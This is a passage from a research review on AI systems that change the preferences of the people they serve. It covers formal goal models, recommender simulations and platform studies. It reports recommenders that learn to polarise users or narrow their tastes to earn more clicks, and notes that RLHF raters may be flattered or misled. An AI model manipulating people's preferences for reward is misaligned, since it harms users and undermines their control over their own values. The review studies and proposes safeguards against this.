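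To use these methods, designers must also draw the right causal diagram, decide which parts of a person's life are delicate, and observe those parts at least partly. A recommender that has only past clicks can't easily separate Ruth's original opinions from those it has already influenced. Training on one post per user would avoid the problem but discard most of the data. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

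The method Farquhar and colleagues propose is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. One example of harm is enough to show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because such preferences already withstand pressure from many directions.

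## Formal models of serving people whose preferences change

Even a system with no incentive to change people's preferences has to decide what to do when those preferences change. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. It may also have contributed to the change. If its training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, it could have learned to soothe her worries about her health rather than keep encouraging her to eat well.

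*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses Alice's case to introduce a mathematical model of the problem. It compares eight goals that a designer could give such an assistant. Some can reward influence that the person may not want, and the others are so cautious that the assistant can often do nothing.

### A person whose evaluations can change

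The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's current frame of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the outside world and the person, according to the probabilities

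P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

In practice, R_θ is whatever a preference-learning method would infer about the person at that moment, so it may include passing moods and mistakes. The same person can give the same event different scores at different times, so the instruction "maximise the reward" is incomplete until the designer decides which of these scores count.

The model defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their frame of mind could take:

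P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

A goal creates an influence incentive if every policy that achieves it best influences the person in this sense.

### The conspiracy example

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. Bob's two selves score the system's actions differently.

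| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Influencing Bob therefore gives the higher total once the horizon exceeds two steps, although his original self would score those three steps at −300. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

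A second example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, but no general rule that uses only the numbers can side with both.

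Adding up moment-by-moment scores can even lead a system to act against the wishes of every version of a person. In another example, someone's original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but over three steps the system earns 45 points (0 + 20 + 25) by influencing the person twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for never influencing them. This calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which philosophers and economists dispute.

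### Serving the preferences someone started with

A designer could instead score everything by the person's initial preferences, so that a later change of mind wouldn't raise the system's score. With this goal, the system would leave the original Bob alone. The previous section described a similar proposal, which rewards a recommender for the clicks a user's original self would have made.

However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, it will convert him again, even though he now objects. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more. The researchers also give a less extreme example, in which a therapy chatbot learns its client's preferences at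 the outset. If the client approves of an unhealthy way of thinking at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging it, though he might otherwise have come to question it.

A system can also lock in preferences by preventing harmless experiences. In one example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game, and doing a task makes the person like it more. At first, the person cares about serving soup but not about adding onions. A robot that serves those initial preferences has a reason to stop the person from adding an onion, even when adding one would help the team, because the person might start to enjoy it. A robot that maximizes the sum of moment-by-moment enjoyment scores has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes adding onions can earn more points than someone who likes handling plates. This robot might block the plates until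 the person starts adding onions.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also turn the person against them. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

This case is based on one that Parfit (1984) described from his own life in *Reasons and Persons*, to which Carroll, Foote and colleagues added the misery. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then did lose it, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile.

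Parfit used the case against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to past, present and future desires. That view implies that he had a strong reason to write poems in middle age, which most people would find hard to believe. A defender could reply that past desires don't count because the person no longer has them. But the person doesn't yet have their future desires either, so the defender must explain why those should count. The designer of an assistant has the same difficulty justifying a rule that favours the earlier or the later person.

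Another of Parfit's cases, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians*, resembles Alice's. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise to refuse if he changes his mind. If he does change his mind, she will face the same choice as Alice's assistant.

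### Why changing the horizon is not a cure

Influencing Bob brings a benefit only after two steps, so a shorter optimisation horizon might remove the incentive to influence him. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the horizon, which work in different directions.

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** A system that plans for five steps can't learn a way of changing someone that takes ten.
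- **Influence has more time to pay off.** The first attempt to influence Bob costs the system 110 points compared with leaving him alone, and each later one gains 90.
- **Long-term costs become visible.** Clickbait wins a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that considers only the present step will choose it every time, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it.

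A myopic system, which optimizes only for short-term reward, still has some incentives to influence its users. Optimizing over a longer horizon can remove clickbait, but it could also let the system learn how to make its users addicted.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a long horizon always creates an influence incentive. It covers a simplified world with finitely many states, no randomness, and a person who can change only once. Suppose the system could earn a higher average reward per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises moment-by-moment reward will change the person. The proof relies on the fact that the system loses reward only once but gains it at every later step, so over enough steps the gains exceed the loss, however large it is. The same logic applies to Bob's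 case, although the theorem doesn't formally cover it because he can change back.

When the gains from influence fade, the incentive to influence may have no simple relation to the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a system that influences the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step.

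| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested just 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A recommender may choose one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. After each round, engineers retrain it on the sessions its choices produced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that repeating this process amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will eventually choose as if it had planned the whole session. Real platforms may not reach that point, because accurate prediction is difficult, users and videos keep changing,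 and other programs filter and reorder the results.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

| Goal | Whose evaluation counts | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The person living through a moment is the one who judges it | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so even a one-step system would convert Bob |
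| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system gains nothing by changing the judge | It can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives no credit for helping people change for the better, and it would still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | It rules out influence | Often only inaction meets the condition |
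| Myopic reward | The person at the present step only | The system can't plan to change anyone for later gain | It still allows clickbait, and the system may be less useful |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | It works well if the designer chooses well | The designer may choose badly, and serving that version can still turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No version does worse than it would without the system | Often only inaction meets the condition |

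The natural-shift goal relies on an estimate of the natural preference shift, which is how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. The path-specific objectives in the previous section can use the same baseline.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can fit more than one row of the table, depending on what counts as a step. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The rater's verdict therefore resembles a final reward if each word is a step, but a myopic reward if each whole answer is a step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues present these matches as informal. The matches depend on assumptions that real training rarely meets, including that the system can work out a person's frame of mind from what it observes.

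The paper's examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the scores themselves. The examples prove that each goal can fail but can't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also assumes that the designer knows how every version of a person would score every event. The researchers argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a goal remains difficult even with perfect information.

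### Requiring every possible self to agree

The last goal in the table, ParetoUD, allows influence but sets a strict condition, which the researchers call unambiguous desirability. For every θ that the person could reach:

expected total score from R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total score from R_θ under doing nothing

Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making things worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor agree that remaining undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

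Doing nothing always meets the condition, and in harder cases it is the only policy that does. The original Bob rejects conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. For the same reason, the trainer must never nudge Diana.

Even a version of the person that only a manipulative policy could produce has a veto. Suppose that months of angry articles about housing could turn Ruth into someone who would rather read nothing than a sober article about it. That possible Ruth could stop the assistant from showing sober articles to the present Ruth, even if the assistant would never show her the angry ones.

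The designer must also decide what counts as doing nothing, because a policy that passes the test against one baseline may fail it against another. For a social media feed, doing nothing might mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts or having no platform at all. In the clickbait example, the researchers treated showing ordinary news as inaction and acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

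### Combining a person's different selves

The requirement that every self agree generalises an idea from the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) asks whether this means their judgment before or after the nudge, since a nudge may make people like a result they would not have sought. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, addresses the worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Pettigrew answers that people should approve both before and after the nudge.

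In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew also considers how people should make such choices for themselves. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may now value a life without children but would value being a parent after adopting. Pettigrew recommends that this person decide as if they were a group made up of their past, present and future selves. According to a University of Bristol description of the project, the group's verdict is a weighted average of what each self values, so no single self has a veto.

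The answer then depends on the weights. If the scores of Bob's two selves are on the same scale, a weighted average favours showing him conspiracy theories unless his original self has more than about 65% of the weight. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider Pettigrew's approach a significant step forward, but they see a problem when a plan has many steps, because even reasonable weights can make the plan inconsistent if someone reconsiders them at each decision.

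### Learning what people want to want

Bob and Diana have the same scores but may differ in their meta-preferences. Tired Diana may wish that she liked exercise, while the original Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. The model cannot directly represent this difference, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one set of preferences to another.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender needs to know which preferences people want to have. They object to methods that remove the incentive to change people or penalise unnatural changes, because these methods don't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably welcome a recommender that helped. A system that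 prevented all change could leave people with tastes they want to lose.

Disapproving of one's own taste is different from wanting to change it. Someone may feel guilty about enjoying a film without wanting to stop enjoying it. A system that treated every guilty pleasure as a request to change the person's tastes would sometimes be wrong.

The paper suggests two ways to find out what people want. A recommender could predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them, such as that they like musicals from the 1970s, and discard the inference if they say it is wrong. Asking permission is harder, because the system must predict how a single recommendation will change a person's preferences.

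Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might change both. They admit that a recommender could try to change someone's meta-preferences first, then change their preferences with their apparent consent. They leave open how easy this would be and report no experiments.

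The economist David George, whose work Carroll, Foote and colleagues summarise, argued that meta-preferences can serve as a standard for judging changes in preferences as long as they don't shift together with the preferences they concern. If Bob came to like conspiracy theories but still wished he didn't, a system could learn that something had gone wrong by asking him. If he also became proud of his new beliefs, asking wouldn't reveal the problem. A record of his earlier wishes would show the change, but using it to overrule him would bring back the problem of lock-in.

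### The case for learning individual preferences

Most language models learn from many people's ratings rather than one person's, and developers usually combine these ratings into a single reward. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the result suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% get answers they like less. A user with minority preferences about length, formality and tone is badly served on all three.

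Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to this kind of training, which uses numerical scores, and concludes from it only that any way of combining preferences involves a value judgment. The practical evidence includes the LaMP benchmark, on which personalised models did 15–30% better than models that ignored who the user was.

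Gârbacea concedes that a model with a detailed picture of someone's values and weaknesses could also manipulate that person more effectively. It might gradually shift the person's preferences to suit its owner and then appear to be serving the person's wishes, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering". A model could also lock in someone's values without trying to change them, by satisfying current preferences so well that the person never has a reason to reconsider. In either case, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, the system helps produce the evidence it learns from.

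In reply, Gârbacea argues that a model trained on combined preferences influences people too, by making them more alike. The paper cites a study in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. Combined preferences can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing preferences from one user to a whole population, whose values shift between generations and when circumstances change.

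Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which models would adapt freely in style, tone, length and level of expertise. They would adapt on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards, and never on factual accuracy or harm to others. People could inspect, correct and delete what the model had learned about them, and the model would still expose them to a range of views. Gârbacea considers the risks manageable with these limits, but doesn't test whether the limits would prevent manipulation.

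Gârbacea's limits on adaptation depend on what a preference is about, while a system's incentive to influence preferences depends on its reward. For example, Gârbacea would let a model adapt freely to preferences about answer length. But if training rewards long conversations, an assistant can gain by teaching a user to expect long answers, and it will then be giving the user what they want each time they ask for one.

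## Simulations of recommenders that shift their users' tastes

The proofs and examples so far show that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not whether a trained system would act on it. Researchers have mostly studied that question with simulated users, programs that choose items according to a rule. A platform can observe only clicks, but researchers running a simulation can read the users' tastes directly and test the same users with several recommenders. However, they also have to decide how those tastes change, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

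### Loops that need no incentive

A recommender can make people behave more alike even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users, each of whom picked one item per round. Each item had a fixed value to each user, who knew most of that value in advance but also favoured items near the top of the recommended list. An item in tenth place had 16% of the appeal it would have had in first place.

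The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true values. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and followed it for another 50. In another, they retrained each one every round on choices that its own recommendations had influenced. They then paired similar users and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

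When the recommenders were trained only once, this overlap rose slightly above the level that ideal recommendations produced, then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, with no corresponding gain in value for users. The users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. This is exposure bias across a community, because the recommender treats choices it prompted as evidence of taste. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for this bias reduced the overlap and increased the value users received.

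Similar loops occur on live platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a video platform's bedtime reminders increased late-night use, and the recommender then learned from that behaviour.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets tastes change as well. The simulated user has an interest score for each of 100 items, and the system shows five at a time. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and a score of 1 gives 73%. For about half the items, each click raises the score slightly and each failure to click lowers it by the same amount. For the rest, the effect is reversed, so the user tires of what they click.

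Suppose the amount is 0.01 and the user's interest score for an item starts at 1. The first showing then raises the score by an average of 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.005. As the score rises, clicks become more likely and the score rises faster. A score that starts at −1 falls in the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, which this simulation meets, a score will eventually move without limit in one direction if the system keeps showing the item.

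The simulation ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps each. All except the random one soon concentrated on about five items, which had also become the user's favourites. Tastes changed fastest with a recommender that knew how strongly each item reinforced interest and always showed the strongest five. That strategy also gets the most clicks in the long run in this simulation. Tastes changed second fastest with a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly, followed by Thompson sampling and then by a method that tries every new item before returning to old ones. Random recommendations also changed tastes, but slowly.

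Better knowledge of the user's current tastes therefore sped up the change. Adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge sped it up further, because the system happened to find items that reinforced interest more strongly, but larger amounts of randomness slowed it down. A steady supply of new items stopped the runaway growth under Thompson sampling, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

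### Shifts that a learner causes in its own data

Most of Jiang and colleagues' recommenders changed users' tastes as a side effect of pursuing immediate clicks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner will change people because doing so improves its results. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a crash-prediction program trained in summer will encounter different data when winter makes the roads snowy, but it did not cause that shift. If its warnings help drivers avoid crashes, the program has caused a shift that is beneficial.

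A recommender graded on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing what they like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as if it didn't exist. They built two very simple tests to find out which training methods keep this kind of incentive hidden.

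In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. Predicting zero for each is best at any single step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes all the error in the first number next time. A program can therefore lower its error over many steps by making a bad prediction on purpose. It passes the test if it doesn't do this.

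The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 0.5 more reward at the present step and 1 less at the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating corresponds to accepting fewer clicks from Ruth this winter to give her a taste that will produce more clicks in the spring.

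Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. It adjusts the program using only the error or reward at the current step, so a benefit that arrives one step later does not strengthen the behaviour that caused it.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes learning programs automatically by training many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from the present step, but selection favored copies that were benefiting from their own earlier moves. Many populations failed the tests, especially large ones with short intervals between selections.

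Some failed even when selection used only one step of reward. A learner that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 per step, and one that has been defecting earns −0.5. Because a learner usually acts as it did one step earlier, selection can favour cooperators without using later rewards.

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no selection process. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Because it tends to repeat its actions, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting; without these, it always learned to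 defect.

These tests support the earlier warning that engineers can select for long-term influence by repeatedly retraining a myopic system and keeping the best version.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, the remedy that Farquhar and colleagues later tested. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that each one moves on before it can benefit from the changes it has made. A learner that cooperates therefore helps its successor, which may be a rival in the next selection. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

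The researchers then built a small news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Whenever the system puts an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in that type of article rises. Users also become more likely to return if they like the top article, so the audience can change. A neural network learns to predict which article each user will choose.

Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. In most runs, a single type of user eventually made up nearly the whole audience. Better predictions don't fully explain the extra change, because once accuracy passed about 60%, recommenders with population-based training changed users more than equally accurate ones without it. Below that level they changed users less, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

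Context swapping did not noticeably slow these changes. The method assumes that the copies of the environment stay similar, but each group of users develops differently. What works for one group may therefore fail for another. Krueger and colleagues also note that their main results hold only if the user types start out about equally common and the audience changes faster than individual interests.

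### A recommender that learned to polarise

Krueger and colleagues' recommender learned by predicting choices, and an outer process selected among copies of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to plan ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The simulated users start with these chances of clicking.

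| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, that user's chance of clicking left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Likewise, right-wing users shown left-wing posts tend to become more likely to click right-wing ones, up to the same limit. Centrists' preferences don't change.

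The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning and then observed it making recommendations to each user 10,000 times. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts to these users, who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training.

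A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user seven or eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those posts raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts to the 75% limit, the last 15 posts bring about 11 clicks instead of 6.

This recommender kept only six numbers, the counts of posts shown and clicks received for each source, and was given no model of political opinion. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the behaviour user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

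In this simulation, a simple rule got about as many clicks as the manipulative policy. It recommended the first 10 posts at random and then stuck with the source that had done best. The rule also polarised users a little, since some of its random posts came from the opposing side. Yet training runs kept producing the manipulative policy. A designer who compared the two systems only by clicks would have had little reason to notice the difference.

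The researchers used a basic form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy in a problem this small. Industrial systems use neural networks and choose among millions of items, so they lack this guarantee and may never find a manipulative policy.

### Forecasting what a new recommender will do to people

Ideally, a platform would discover such a policy before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, based on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose.

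A neural network takes a user's history as input and estimates the probability of each set of preferences the user might have next. To link preferences to choices, the researchers assume a version of the choice formula for lists with more than two options. Applying this formula to the estimated preferences gives the probability that the user will choose each item in the next list. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices users actually made. The network learns how preferences change by training on choices in order, so the researchers don't have to specify this themselves.

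To forecast the effect of a new recommender on Ruth, the program would:

1. Estimate her current preferences from her past lists and choices.
2. Let the new recommender produce a list of articles for her.
3. Draw a simulated choice from that list, using her estimated preferences.
4. Add the list and the choice to her history, and repeat.

Running this many times gives a range of possible futures for Ruth. Doing the same for thousands of users shows how the new recommender would tend to shift their tastes as a group.

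Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These users followed a rule from economics in which people gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be offered. The network learned from 7,500 short histories and estimated preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rule. It also accurately predicted what would happen to users who received random recommendations, although it had not seen data from a purely random recommender. Its estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule. The wrong rule also made its predictions of users' choices worse, so a platform could detect the problem from data it already has.

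### Penalising departures from natural change

A forecast does not say which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues approximate the natural preference shift by what happens to users under random recommendations, which at least do not steer them towards any goal. They then value the items a user chose by three standards and train the recommender to maximise the total:

score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

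Suppose a recommender gives Ruth a taste for angry housing articles. Each one might be worth 5 by her current tastes, but only 1 by her original tastes and 1 by the tastes she would have developed from random articles, for a total of 7. A sober article worth 3 by all three standards totals 9, so the recommender scores higher by leaving her taste alone.

The researchers compared recommenders with and without the two additional terms. Some were myopic, and others used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The results below come from training and testing with the true rule for how users change.

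| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving most users to one narrow range of preferences. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had a value of −0.08. With the penalty, that value rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not accept it. The improvement in the total is less informative, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that total.

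A real platform would not know the true rule, so the researchers repeated the exercise using only the learned forecast. The penalised recommender again scored far higher when judged by users' initial preferences, at 5.61 compared with −1.24, and engagement fell only from 6.40 to 5.48. But the forecasts overestimated how well the dangerous recommenders would do. For the one trained without a penalty on the learned forecast, the predicted total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The forecasts still ranked the penalised recommenders above the others, so a platform could have used them to choose between systems, though not to judge how much harm a system would do.

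The penalty has the same weaknesses as the initial-reward and natural-shift goals in the previous section. Random recommendations are also an imperfect substitute for having no recommender, because they too changed users' tastes in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

### How much depends on the simulated users

The researchers built these users to be changeable. Krueger and colleagues say that the shifts are built into their news simulation, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase a reinforcement learning recommender's reward. Carroll's group made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more reward by moving users towards those preferences.

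The simulations also use conflicting rules for how people change. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, seeing an article on a subject always increases interest in that subject. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, seeing the other side's posts increases interest in one's own side. Each rule has some support in psychology or in studies of social media, but they give opposite predictions for a left-wing reader who sees a right-wing article. In both simulations, some of the trained systems found and used the route to higher reward that the designers had built in. The simulations are therefore good evidence of what optimisers do when users' preferences can be changed, but not of how changeable real people's preferences are.

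Instead of writing such a rule by hand, researchers can have a language model play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. After about 20 pages of recommendations, the users tended to give higher ratings to films in the genres they had seen most. The researchers call for more validation with other data. The language model's training data probably described this effect, so the simulation may be reproducing a known finding rather than providing new evidence for it.

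*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) starts its simulation from real film ratings. It finds that a system that maximises clicks can move users towards harmful material even if it never recommends any, because their changed interests lead them to find it themselves. The ratings determine only the users' initial preferences, so the researchers still had to assume how recommendations would change them.

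In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based more of their simulation on real data. They started with the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site, then simulated two more years, retraining eight types of recommender every month. Simulated users were active on the same days as the real ones and chose the same number of items. The researchers varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always.

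Each person's choices became more concentrated on a few items over time. This happened at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The rule for independent choices may explain much of it, because it drew 40% of the options from things the person had already chosen and another 40% from popular items. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations listened to a wider variety of music than those who relied on them less.

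The effect on similarity between users depended on the data. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled as users went from no reliance on recommendations to complete reliance. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%. The effect Chaney and colleagues found, that recommenders make people more alike, may therefore be strong for some catalogues and almost absent for others.

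### Records of real users

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) provides TikTok data to compare with Jiang and colleagues' prediction that interests narrow to a handful of items. The study collected viewing histories from 100 users and used an AI model to sort about 2.65 million videos into 100 topics. On a typical day, a person spent about half their viewing time on five topics. Over six months, however, their top five topics took up only 22% of their time, because the leading topics kept changing. Any five topics would take up 5% if viewing were spread evenly, so people did have lasting favourites, but most of their viewing was of other topics. Their feeds also became more individual over time instead of converging on what was popular.

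These histories don't show what the same people would have watched without TikTok's recommender, and they can't separate changes in taste from changes in what the system offered. Nearly all the participants were under 35. The results are evidence against rapid, permanent narrowing of the kind in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but a slower or subtler influence is still possible.

A feed can also narrow while the person's tastes stay the same. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes automated accounts with fixed interests, such as food or gaming. TikTok soon showed each account more videos on its subject. After that, when a food account received an unrelated video, the next one was about food roughly half the time. If Ruth's feed filled up with housing articles, that alone would not show that she had become more interested in housing.

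Goodreads, a site for readers, introduced a recommender in 2011, and the range of genres its users read gradually narrowed after 2012. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear evidence that the recommender caused this, since the catalogue and the readers' histories were also growing over the same period.

Commercial results are equally hard to interpret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live video recommender whose designers used reinforcement learning because they expected each recommendation to affect what users wanted later. One change to the training method increased watch time by 0.85%, and another nearly tripled how often the system proposed videos from outside its usual top ranks. The designers did not test whether any of the gain came from changes in users' preferences, so it may reflect a better selection of videos.

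## Evidence from training language models on user approval

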